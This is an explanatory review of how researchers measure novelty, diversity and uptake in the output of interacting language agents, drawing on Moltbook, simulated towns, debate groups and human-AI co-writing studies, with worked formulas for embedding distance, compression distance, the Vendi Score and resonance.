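# Do populations of interacting language agents produce novel, useful content or noise? Measures and evidence

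## Groups of language agents and what counts as new, useful or noise

A language agent is a program in which a large language model reads its surroundings, keeps some memory and acts by writing text or calling tools. Since 2023 researchers and hobbyists have put these programs together in groups: a simulated town, panels that argue over a question, and, since January 2026, a public social network with more than two million registered accounts. These groups write more than any person could read. People who study the output disagree about whether it contains anything new and, if it does, whether the new part is useful. They disagree partly because they use the word "new" for at least three different claims.

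### What goes into an agent's output

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agentic version as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness repeatedly assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress, without a person at each step.

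OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, is a convenient example because its owner can inspect its parts on disk. Any language model can run inside it (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*), and much of what distinguishes one agent from another is a handful of editable text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's character. IDENTITY.md covers how it appears to others. MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, often written by the agent itself. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* also describes a folder of raw daily notes, from which the agent occasionally adds the important parts to MEMORY.md.

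All of this text, along with whatever the agent has just read, goes into the context, which is the text the model processes when it produces its next words. The context has a fixed size, so a long memory file leaves less room for the task. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other access to the past. A post by another agent can therefore have an effect only if it enters the context, and a lasting effect only if the harness then saves something about it. Much of the later argument about whether agents influence one another depends on that second condition.

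An agent's writing depends on the model, the prompt, the contents of its memory files and what other agents have shown it, and an outside reader can rarely tell which of these produced a given sentence. Lewis describes a case where the source is easier to identify. In July 2024 she set up a character on Butterflies, an early social app for bots, and instructed it to apply existentialism to itself. Within hours it had drifted into a stock science-fiction plot about a malevolent AI, with killer drones and destroyed cities, and it took up nothing from other bots' replies. This is one anecdote about a primitive bot, but nobody had prompted for that plot, so it probably came from the model's training.

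The variety of agents' output also depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Suppose the model gives three candidate words 70%, 20% and 10%. At temperature 1, the program uses those figures unchanged. At 0.5, they become roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, and the output becomes more predictable. At 2, they become 52%, 28% and 20%, and unlikely words appear more often. Anyone can therefore make a group of agents more varied by raising the temperature, but raising it far enough makes the text incoherent. This is the first reason not to treat variety as a measure of worth.

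### Four settings

Simulated societies are the oldest setting that researchers study. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a virtual town for a few days. The agents organised social events, formed relationships and coordinated their plans, although nobody had explicitly programmed them to. The experiment is now dated, with few agents and models from 2023, but it set the pattern for later work, including Project Sid in 2024, which had about a thousand agents. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues fairly criticise such simulations because their designers supply the goals, memory and social context, so the environment is built to bring out social behaviour.

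Social networks for agents are larger and less structured. The first was Chirper.ai, which had about 65,000 agents running for months on preset models, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). Moltbook followed in 2026. Its agents come from outside the platform, each with its own owner and configuration, and are usually also used as personal assistants.

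Debate and idea groups are much smaller than the social networks. A few agents answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own. After some rounds, the experimenter collects a final answer or a list of ideas. If the question has a known solution, the experimenter can directly test whether the discussion helped, which isn't possible in the social networks.

The last setting is a chain, which works like the children's game of telephone. One agent rewrites a text, the next agent sees only that rewrite and rewrites it, and so on. Chains let researchers study how content changes when nothing outside the chain corrects it. If many different starting texts end up at the same theme or form, researchers call that theme or form an attractor.

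Chains and most debate groups are closed loops, in which agents read only what they and other agents have written. Moltbook takes in outside material, although it looks like a closed loop, because its agents also work with their owners' calendars, code and phones and bring some of that content with them. Findings from chains may therefore not apply to Moltbook, and vice versa, for reasons unrelated to how capable the agents are.

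### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, had bought a computer for the purpose, installed OpenClaw on it and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he told the agent he wanted a site like Reddit where only agents could post directly, and the two soon had a working prototype. The site has posts, threaded comments, upvotes and downvotes, and topic communities called submolts, such as m/todayilearned. People can read the site but are not supposed to post, though at first it had no way to enforce this rule.

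An owner signs an agent up for Moltbook by sending it one message with a link to an instruction file. The agent follows the instructions to register an account and returns a link, and the owner then claims the account with a public post on X. Willison (2026) described this process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the launch.

Agents visit Moltbook because a scheduled checklist includes a visit, and this explains a lot about the content. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, every 30 minutes by default, and runs it through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The Moltbook instructions add an entry to that checklist. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent is to fetch another file from Moltbook's server, follow it and note the time. The fetched file lists the steps of a visit, such as checking the feed and perhaps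 commenting or posting.

Published accounts give the interval as either four hours or 30 minutes, and both are correct for different dates. The text that Willison copied on 30 January reads "every 4+ hours". Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. Press reports from January that mention 30 minutes probably confused the interval with that of OpenClaw's own timer, which runs every 30 minutes whether or not a Moltbook visit is due.

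After the switch, agents came by more often, but the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% because posts multiplied faster than comments. Many newcomers also arrived that week, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the new interval. Around 1 March the site rewrote the instruction file again, adding a rule against posting just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by 48%, though they had only four days of data after the change. They also found that 63.4% of all posts were in a single community, m/general, which every posting example in the instruction files used as its target. Trends in Moltbook's content may therefore reflect edits to these files, which is a reason to check for edits before treating a trend as evidence about agent societies.

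Researchers disagree about which of these systems give agents memory. Li and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have their own memory and that Generative Agents do not, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the reverse. Zerhoudi and colleagues are right about Generative Agents, since stored memories were central to its design. Neither account is fully right about Moltbook, where whether an agent remembers a conversation depends on its owner's configuration and on what the agent happens to save. An OpenClaw agent can write to its memory files, but under the checklist entry that Willison reproduced, it only has to store the time of its visit.

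The site grew so fast that its own numbers are hard to use. Willison's screenshot from 30 January shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. A few days later the site claimed 1.5 million agents, and by June about 2.9 million, of which people had verified some 207,000. The verified count is closer to the number of agents that write anything. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 185,000 active agents behind over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The number of people behind the accounts is far lower still.

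On 10 March 2026 Meta agreed to buy the platform, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). DW (2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and that Meta did not disclose the price. The site is still running under Meta's ownership, but most of the research covers the rush of activity in its first weeks, before the sale.

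### Three meanings of "new", and why none of them means "useful"

An agent's post may be new relative to what the same agent has written before, what other agents were writing during the same days, or everything people have already written, much of which the model absorbed in training.

A post can be new compared with the agent's own earlier posts, with other agents' posts, or with everything people have written, and it can easily be new in one of these senses but not another. An agent that posts about consciousness on Monday and phone automation on Tuesday has changed its subject, though a thousand other agents may have covered both on Monday. An agent that repeats one eccentric theory every day differs from its peers but not from its own earlier posts. Agents running the same model could even converge on a sentence that no person had ever written, which would make it new to the world but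 common on their platform.

Researchers can compare an agent's posts with its own past posts and with those of its peers, usually by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. For example, "I forget everything between sessions" and "my memory starts empty each morning" share no words, but a good embedding places them near each other. An agent is varied if its posts lie far apart, and distinctive if they lie far from other agents' posts.

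There is no such shortcut for the human record, because nobody has all of it in one place to compare against. Researchers instead rely on web searches, expert judges or problems known to be unsolved. Even with a complete record, the verdict would depend on how finely judges distinguish one idea from another. Lewis found agents on Moltbook using the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced, as a working model of how an agent persists from one session to the next. The puzzle is old, but its application to an agent's memory files must be recent. Two judges who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the result is a cliché or a new idea.

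A post's worth is separate from its novelty. Suppose an agent is writing a post for m/todayilearned. Forty random characters would differ from everything the agent and its peers had written, and almost certainly from everything in any library, but nobody could use them. A competent summary of the manual for the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer, would help a reader who hadn't seen the manual but would contain nothing new. The agent could also combine the tool with something else. One agent that Willison quoted had paired the bridge with Tailscale, a private networking service, to operate its owner's phone from across the internet, and Willison thought the setup guide "really useful". Pairing the bridge with the theory of chess openings would also be a recombination, probably a rarer one, but it would be worthless.

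Content is useful only to some user, and the user differs by setting. In a debate group it may be the experimenter with the answer key. On Moltbook it may be a person who follows the guide or another agent that reuses the trick. Noise is variation that serves no task, reader or later writer. The random string is the clearest example, but a fluent post that nobody has any use for is also noise, and is much harder to spot. Useful change can also be mistaken for a decline. When a debate group's answers grow more alike, their embeddings show a loss of variety, but the cause may be that every agent has found the right answer.

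There are four views on what groups of language agents produce. The most pessimistic is that the longer agents in a closed group read only one another, the fewer distinct meanings they express, even if their vocabulary keeps growing. A second is that agents don't exchange anything, and what looks like conversation is many separate programs posting side by side. A more hopeful view is that agents can build on one another's work, so that a technique or convention introduced by one survives and develops in the writing of others. The fourth is that people deserve the credit, because they write the prompts, set the tasks and, in the case of the Android post, installed the software and connected the phone. Some of these views can be true together, but the first two are in tension. If agents exchange nothing, reading one another cannot be what narrows their output, and the cause must lie in the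 models or in the instructions they share.

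## Measuring how varied the output is

Researchers can choose from many measures to test whether a group of agents' output is becoming less varied. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 that work on embeddings alone. They found one formula in use under three names, and they found that the name Remote-Clique refers to a sum in one paper and a mean in another. Two studies that both report "diversity" may therefore have computed different things, so it is safer to compare their formulas than their labels.

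Su and colleagues, following an older scheme by Stirling, split diversity into three components: how many categories a collection covers, how evenly its texts are divided among them, and how much the categories differ from each other. If agents write about fifty subjects but put 90% of their posts into one, they cover many categories unevenly. They could also divide their posts perfectly evenly among fifty versions of machine consciousness, but those categories would barely differ. A single diversity score combines the three components, and its formula determines how much each one counts.

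### Counting words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. An agent that writes more therefore scores lower than one that writes less with the same vocabulary, unless the researcher compares samples of equal length.

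Vocabulary growth drops the division and simply counts. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let small groups of language models talk for up to 1,000 rounds and cut each run into blocks of ten rounds. If U₁ is the set of words in the first block, U₂ the set in the next, and so on, then

vocabulary after t blocks = size of (U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₜ)

This count can never fall, so a rising curve is not evidence of anything without a baseline. Kong and colleagues' baseline is an imaginary speaker who draws words at random, with the same frequencies as in the transcript. If word w makes up a share p(w) of the transcript, the expected number of different words after n draws is the sum, over all words, of 1 − (1 − p(w))ⁿ. After 500 rounds, the real runs had reached 3,572 different words on average, against 3,382 for the random speaker. Part of that gap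 would appear even if the transcript were shuffled, because a finished transcript contains all of its own words by definition, while the random speaker can miss rare ones by chance.

Neither count distinguishes new ideas from typos. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model grew about 36-fold, and the transcripts filled with word fragments, stray code and several languages at once.

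Word counts can also miss real variety. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) found that giving simulated social media users richer personas made the stances in their posts more varied, but not the wording. Rephrasing the prompt that told agents how to act shifted the lexical diversity between agents over a wider range than replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o. A researcher who compared two models under slightly different prompts could easily mistake the prompt's effect for a difference between the models.

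Li and colleagues measured turnover on Moltbook by tracking n-grams, here sequences of one to five words. They counted each n-gram as active from the first day it appeared to the last, including days in between when nobody used it.

birth rate on day t = n-grams first seen on day t ÷ n-grams active on day t

death rate on day t = n-grams last seen on day t − 1 ÷ n-grams active on day t − 1

The birth and death rates of phrases both settled above zero, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that new phrases keep replacing old ones on the platform. But the observation window distorts both rates. On the first day, every phrase counts as new, however old it is. Towards the last day, a phrase that appears once a fortnight counts as dead if it doesn't recur before data collection stops. A platform whose language never changed would therefore show births falling and deaths rising, which is roughly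 the pattern of Moltbook's first weeks. Long n-grams also inflate the count of new phrases, because even routine writing constantly produces five-word sequences that nobody has used before. Both rates also give a phrase that occurs twice the same weight as one that occurs ten thousand times.

Compression offers a way to find repetition without choosing a unit such as the word. The normalized compression distance (NCD) between texts x and y is

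NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the size of a text after compression and xy is the two texts joined together. Compression programs save space by replacing repeated strings with short references. If y copies x, joining them adds almost nothing and the distance is near 0. If they share no strings, it is near 1. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, averaged this distance over random pairs of an agent's own comments, which is a sensible way to catch agents that paste the same template everywhere. A paraphrase, however, looks almost as different as a text on another subject.

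Short texts cause a worse problem, because compressed files carry a fixed overhead. Suppose two unrelated comments each compress to 100 bytes, 20 of which are overhead. Joined, they need the overhead only once and compress to 180 bytes, so their distance is (180 − 100)/100 = 0.8 although they have nothing in common. Longer unrelated comments would score closer to 1. Shekkizhar and Earle knew of this problem and did not use NCD to compare comments with posts, because the median comment has only 22 tokens. Yet they used it to compare those same comments with each other, and reported that 67.5% of agents scored 0.8 or more. That figure is weak evidence that the agents vary what they write.

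They also computed the entropy of each agent's words, −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which is high when an agent's usage is spread over many words. Like vocabulary size, entropy rises with the amount of text and with gibberish. For threads, they measured the share of words in each new comment that had not appeared in any earlier comment. This share falls as any thread gets longer, because the common words are soon used up, so it needs to be compared with the share in artificial threads made of comments from unrelated posts.

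### Averaging the distances between texts

Embeddings get around the dependence on exact wording. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for identical texts. The most common measure of variety is the mean of this distance over all pairs of texts. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, computed it for everything an agent wrote on Moltbook in one week. Ten thousand texts make about fifty million pairs, but there is a shortcut. If every embedding has length 1, and R is the length of the average of all n embeddings, then

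mean pairwise distance = 1 − (nR² − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

The formula follows from squaring the sum of the embeddings. The result equals both n²R² and n (from each embedding multiplied by itself) plus the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Identical texts give R = 1 and a distance of 0, while texts with nothing in common give R² = 1/n and a distance of 1.

Su and colleagues tested this measure and others on collections of 10,000 items, some simulated and some from Wikipedia. They varied the number of categories, the balance between them and the distance between them, one at a time. Several of the other measures ranked the collections correctly more reliably than the mean did. Graph entropy, one of a family of measures that summarise the structure of a network linking the texts, performed best overall.

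The mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity increases, a weakness Friedman and Dieng (2022) also criticize in *The Vendi Score*. For k equally large groups of identical posts, with nothing in common between groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from twenty to forty raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975. The measure can also give very different collections the same score. Two unrelated slogans, posted fifty times each, have a mean distance of about 0.5. So do a hundred different posts in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, though most readers would find those posts far more varied.

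### Why a stable average says little

Checking whether the average of each day's embeddings moves is not a reliable substitute for comparing pairs, as the example of a made-up platform shows.

Suppose that every post shares one component, say a tone of earnest reflection, and is otherwise unrelated to all the others. Let the shared part be just large enough for any two posts to have a cosine of 0.25. Each embedding is then 0.5c + √0.75 u, where c is the shared direction and u is a direction that belongs to that post alone. Now average the N posts of one day. The shared part survives in full because every post has it. The private parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, which leaves them with a squared length of only 0.75/N. For the averages of two days this gives

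cosine = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75/N)

The cosine between daily averages is 0.25 with one post a day, 0.971 with 100, and 0.9997 with 10,000, although the posts are equally dissimilar in all three cases. Even if any two posts had a cosine of only 0.05, a platform with 10,000 posts a day would have daily averages with a cosine of 0.998. A stable average rules out a wholesale change of subject, but it gives almost no information about whether the posts are alike.

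Li and colleagues made this comparison on Moltbook and found that the daily averages became nearly identical after the first few days. They also found that the mean similarity of individual posts stayed low, and recognised that the content was still varied. They interpreted the stable average as a sign that the society's centre had settled quickly. But daily posts were climbing into the tens of thousands during the same days, and by the formula above, that growth alone pushes the cosine towards 1.

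The same cancelling affects any study that embeds long stretches of text. When Kong and colleagues compared ten-round blocks, the later half of their long runs was only 0.192 from the opening. In a separate comparison of single messages from similar runs, the 92nd message was about 0.46 from the first, so the choice of unit can more than double the measured distance.

### Measuring from a fixed point

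Other measures avoid averaging over all pairs and ask how far a text lies from something in particular. To find out whether an agent stands out, Lai and colleagues took each of its texts, looked up the five nearest texts that other agents wrote in the same week, and averaged the distances. In symbols, with n texts x and d for cosine distance,

peer distinctiveness = (1/5n) × Σ d(x, y), summed over every x and its five nearest y

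The measure allows at most one neighbour per author, so a single spammer cannot supply all five. It shows whether anyone else is writing nearly the same thing, which the mean over all pairs would hide.

Distinctiveness falls as a platform grows, even if nobody changes how they write, because a larger pool of posts is more likely to contain one that resembles any given post. Lai and colleagues therefore searched a random sample of 250,000 texts in any week that had more. Li and colleagues compared each post with its ten nearest neighbours from the same day, and noted that these neighbours became closer as more agents joined. Distinctiveness also falls when other agents take up a good idea. If an agent introduces one on Monday and fifty others adopt it by Friday, the originator's score for that week goes down.

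Lai and colleagues also converted each weekly figure into a rank among the agents active that week, to remove the effect of changes in overall activity. Ranks help identify unusual agents, but they cannot show a general decline because half the agents are always above the median.

In a closed run the natural reference point is the beginning. Kong and colleagues measured

distance from start = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

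where eₜ is the embedding of block t. They found that it rises early and then levels off. A plateau sounds like exhaustion, but it need not be. A conversation that jumped to a fresh subject in every block, with a cosine of 0.25 between any two blocks, would sit at a distance of 0.75 from the second block onwards and stay there forever. The height of the plateau matters more than its flatness, and so does the distance between neighbouring blocks, 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), which would be large for that restless conversation and small for one that was stuck.

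Whether an effect appears can depend on which block distance is measured from. Kong and colleagues trained one model with rewards for moving away from what the group had already written. Its distance from the first block exceeded the untrained model's by 0.403, but when they measured from the second block, the difference shrank to 0.094 and was no longer statistically significant, because the training had caused one early jump and little movement after it.

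Finally, researchers can start several runs separately and compare them at the same point in time. The distance between runs is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. A low value means that separate conversations end up with similar content, as an attractor would cause them to. Kong and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.066 with three runs, which give only three pairs, and 0.033 with six runs.

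Gibberish can raise or lower this measure. At temperature 2, Phi-4 produced gibberish, and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02, apparently because the embedding model places all gibberish in about the same spot. The model with the diversity rewards also degenerated into nonsense, but the nonsense differed from run to run, and the distance between runs rose significantly. Kong and colleagues learned that this increase was worthless only by reading the transcripts.

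### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score takes a different approach, borrowed from ecology, where researchers express a forest's diversity as an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species scores 10, but if nine of the ten are very rare, it scores little more than 1. Texts aren't sorted into species, so the Vendi Score uses the similarities between them.

The calculation starts with a table K that contains the similarity of every text to every other, with 1 for a text compared with itself. Divide the table by the number of texts, n, and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative as long as the similarity function is of a suitable kind (cosine is), and they add up to 1. Roughly, each is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is

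Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Identical texts have one nonzero eigenvalue and score 1, while n texts with no similarity have n equal eigenvalues and score n. Ninety copies of one post and ten of an unrelated one have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and score 1.38. The score therefore depends on how evenly the texts are divided among distinct posts, as well as on how many distinct posts there are. It also separates the two collections that the mean distance did not distinguish, since the two slogans score 2 and the hundred posts with a cosine of 0.5 score about 19.

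How much rare items should count is a matter of choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of measures based on the Hill numbers of ecology. A setting called the order controls the weight of rare items. For the ninety-and-ten collection, the score is 2 at order 0, which ignores how common each post is, 1.38 at the standard order 1, and 1.22 at order 2. A study that reports a small change at one order might find a larger one, or none, at another.

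Sample size is a bigger practical problem. A thousand posts with the same cosine of 0.5 would score about 63 instead of 19, even though they are just as similar to each other. Dividing by the number of texts doesn't solve this, because the result then falls as the sample grows. Kong and colleagues kept the sample size fixed so that they could compare early and late text. They drew ten blocks of 16 tokens at a time from each third of a run, averaged the score over 200 draws, and divided it by ten, which puts it between 0.1 and 1. But 16 tokens is about a dozen words, often less than a sentence, so each block may preserve little of an argument.

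### What an embedding responds to

All the measures after the word counts rely on an embedding model to determine how similar texts are. Lai and colleagues say that embedding distance reflects topic, genre, length and the characteristic phrasing of language models, as well as what most people would call novelty. An agent that posts a haiku, then a bug report, then a sales pitch will score as varied even if all three are hackneyed. Answers to the same question may score as similar even when two agents reach opposite conclusions.

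Topic has a large effect on embedding distance. Kong and colleagues sorted about 104,000 utterances into topics by their words alone, without using embeddings. The average distance was 0.412 between utterances on the same topic and 0.677 between utterances on different topics. They also asked two other language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate 200 pairs of text blocks without seeing the distances. The greater the distance, the lower the models tended to rate similarity of meaning (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72), so the measure tracks something a reader can recognise, although these readers were language models. But distance correlated almost as strongly with their ratings for overlap of topic (−0.75 and −0.73). The test therefore supports embedding distance as a measure of subject matter, but gives much weaker evidence that it detects a new argument about an old subject.

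The numbers also depend on the embedding model. Kong and colleagues and Lai and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, while Li and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a much smaller model. Each model spaces texts differently, so a distance of 0.5 under one isn't comparable to 0.5 under another. Some embedding models represent style instead of subject, and would rank the same posts quite differently. Researchers can at least calibrate a model's scale by measuring how far apart unrelated texts are. Lai and colleagues found that unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart under their model, rather than 1, so an agent whose weekly texts are 0.49 apart is writing texts about 55% as far apart as unrelated posts. Studies of Moltbook may disagree partly because they use different models, which researchers could check by running both models on the same posts.

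### Choosing a human baseline

A score for agents is easier to interpret next to a score for people, and Reddit is the usual comparison because it is large, public and organized like Moltbook. But the two populations differ in more than whether their members are human. Lai and colleagues matched their panel of Reddit users to agents by calendar period and minimum time on the site, but not by topic or volume of writing. The panel's texts came from more than 34,000 Reddit communities, and about 90% of them were comments. Among the 30,076 regularly active agents, comments made up only 7% of a typical agent's output, though the share was 48% for agents that stayed at least four weeks and had an identifiable owner. A person who comments on football and then on tax law will score as more varied than an agent that writes essays in m/general, regardless of the quality of their writing.

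When Kong and colleagues compared single messages, they found that Reddit threads moved 0.327 further from their first comment than the models' conversations did from their first message. But the models' messages differed greatly in length from the Reddit comments. Adjusting statistically for length reduced the gap to 0.209, or to 0.250 with a different form of the adjustment, so length accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap.

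They then ran a stricter comparison. The researchers gave groups of three models six questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit and compared 20,000 tokens of model conversation with 20,000 tokens of human replies to the same question, cut into windows of equal size. On average, the human text was at a distance of 0.507 from its starting window, and the models' text was at 0.367. The human text was further away on all six questions, and the average gap of 0.140 was still 0.126 after adjusting for the larger number of people in the Reddit threads. This is much better evidence than the unmatched comparison, although six questions are few. An r/AskReddit thread is also an unusual kind of conversation, because hundreds of strangers each supply their own anecdote. Three colleagues in a long meeting would be a fairer match for three agents, and they might also repeat themselves a lot.

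### Words, meaning and worth

Separating variety of wording from variety of meaning requires applying at least one measure of each to the same texts. Vocabulary, n-gram turnover, entropy and compression all measure wording. Pairwise distance, peer distinctiveness, the distances within and between runs, and the Vendi Score measure meaning when they use embeddings of meaning, but this makes them sensitive to topic and length. If vocabulary grows while the Vendi Score of equal-sized samples falls, that is reasonable evidence that agents are expressing a narrower range of ideas in new words. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, also points out that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, so somebody has to decide which differences matter before measuring them.

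None of these scores measures how valuable the output is. They fall just as far when a debate group agrees on a wrong answer as when it agrees on the right one. Friedman and Dieng advise using their score together with a separate measure of quality, and the same advice applies to the other scores.

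## Measuring whether new content lasts and is taken up

A random string and a useful trick can have the same diversity score. Later reuse may distinguish them, because other agents have a reason to reuse the trick but not the string. Several measures therefore compare a text with later texts as well as earlier ones.

### Surprise before and after

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, devised a measure that studies of AI writing have since borrowed. Their material was 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament, which sat until 1791. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to express each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. They then calculated how much each speech would surprise a listener who expected the mixture of an earlier one. If sᵢ is the share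 of topic i in the speech and rᵢ is its share in the earlier speech,

surprise = Σ sᵢ log₂(sᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. A speech's novelty is its average surprise relative to the w speeches before it, and its transience is its average surprise relative to the w speeches after it. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when a speech departs from earlier speeches and later ones stay close to it.

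Suppose 90% of the words in earlier posts are about memory and 10% are about phone automation, while the words in a new post are split evenly between the two topics. The new post's novelty is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits. If later posts are also split evenly, its transience is 0 and its resonance is 0.74. If they return to 90/10, its transience is 0.74 and its resonance is 0.

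A post that only imitates a change can have positive resonance. With a window of two, the second post to split evenly matches only one of its two predecessors, so its resonance is 0.37 if the change lasts. Resonance can also be positive when content narrows. If a group that used to split its posts evenly switches for good to 90/10, the first post to do so has a resonance of 0.53.

In the assembly, speeches that were more novel also had more resonance on average, over windows of up to about 100 speeches, or roughly a day of debate. Robespierre scored above average on both measures. The conservative Abbé Maury had low novelty but above-average resonance, because he kept debates on their current subject.

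Low resonance did not always mean failure. In a sample of committee reports that the assembly passed without debate, average novelty was 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, while resonance was only 0.14 above it. These reports became policy, and the deputies stopped discussing them because nothing was left to dispute. Agents could likewise stop mentioning a fix because it solved their problem.

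A text can have high resonance without influencing anyone. When Moltbook edits its instruction file and thousands of agents change subject, the first agent to post after the edit will score well even if no other agent reads its post. To show influence, a researcher would have to compare agents that had the post in their context with similar agents that didn't.

### Who leads when people and models write together

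In a museum in Aarhus, visitors took turns with GPT-4o to write stories, each new visitor continuing where the last had stopped. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed 27 of these stories, with 3,230 contributions from visitors. They measured novelty and transience with a language model's predictions rather than with topics. A turn's novelty was how improbable its words were given the preceding 128 tokens, and its transience was how improbable the next 128 tokens were given the turn. The visitors' turns were more novel than GPT-4o's. According to the abstract, such patterns weakened when a second model replaced the visitors, but Fundal and colleagues describe computing novelty only on the museum stories.

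A second experiment paired each of 87 people with one of four models for ten turns each. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, subtracted the improbability of each turn without context, so that a rare word would not count as a new direction for the story. A negative score means that the context made the turn easier to predict. People's turns were more novel, averaging −1.42 against −2.08 for models. They also made what came next easier to predict, with a transience of −1.03 against −0.68 for models.

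These figures suggest that the models followed people's lead, but a model always wrote the turn after a person's. Because models are trained to continue the text they are given, almost any partner might look influential. Pairs of people would provide a baseline, which Fundal and Bizzoni acknowledge they lacked.

Both studies also conclude that "more surprising turns tend to stick", because resonance rises with novelty. In the second experiment, one extra unit of novelty went with 0.941 more resonance for people and 0.837 for models, and the museum figures were similar (0.973 and 0.842). But resonance is defined as novelty minus transience, so the slope would be 1 even if novelty and transience were unrelated. Fundal and Bizzoni point out this algebraic link and also report the slopes for transience, which are 0.059 for people and 0.164 for models. A surprising turn was therefore slightly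 more likely to fade, and its novelty gave little indication of whether it would. Even a transcript in random order would usually give a positive slope, so the slope from a shuffled transcript is a better baseline than zero.

### What a comment adds, and whether it belongs

Moltbook threads call for simpler measures, because most comments are short and few have replies. Shekkizhar and Earle extended their measure of new words to two-word sequences and to compression. For a comment c and the text T of all earlier comments,

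gain in words = word sequences in c that are absent from T ÷ word sequences in c

gain in compression = (C(T + c) − C(T)) ÷ C(c)

C is again the size after compression. If a thread compresses to 1,000 bytes, a new comment alone to 100, and the two together to 1,060, the comment's gain is 0.6. Both versions compare new content only with what came before it, so random characters score close to the maximum.

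Specificity catches that case by testing whether a comment fits the post it appears under better than it fits other posts. Let J(c, p) be the number of content words that comment c and post p share, divided by the number of different content words in the two together. Then

specificity = J(c, p) − average of J(c, r) over ten random posts r

To account for paraphrases, another version replaces J with the cosine similarity of the embeddings. A generic comment such as "Great insight, thanks for sharing" matches every post equally poorly, so it scores about zero, as did most of the Moltbook comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how closely each of 2,000 comments responded to its post, and its ratings had rank correlations of 0.56 with J and 0.59 with the embedding version. Shekkizhar and Earle had deliberately included 500 comments with high specificity, which probably raised both correlations.

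The word-based version penalises short comments. If a comment has six content words, all taken from a post with thirty, its J is 0.2, while a comment that copies the whole post has a J of 1. Shekkizhar and Earle found that longer comments were more specific and inferred that they engaged more with the post. Some of that increase comes from the formula, although the embedding version showed the same pattern. High gain and high specificity together are better evidence of a contribution than either alone, because random text has low specificity and a copy has low gain.

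### Following single claims through a discussion

Tracking whole posts is a crude way to study uptake, because other agents may adopt one point from a post and ignore the rest. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents RIVER, a method that splits each text into claims and follows them separately. A language model splits the text and gives each claim a stance score from 0 (the agent rejects it) to 1 (the agent strongly supports it). A second model scores how closely pairs of claims correspond, and only scores of 0.8 or more count as a match. Claims that the original news report does not support are classed as extensions.

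Jiang and colleagues compute six measures from these scores, including unity, which measures convergence. For each claim by one agent, they find the best match among another agent's claims and multiply the match score by one minus the difference in stance. They average the results over claims and over all pairs of agents. If two agents make nearly the same claim (a match score of 0.9) with stances of 1.0 and 0.6, that claim contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54.

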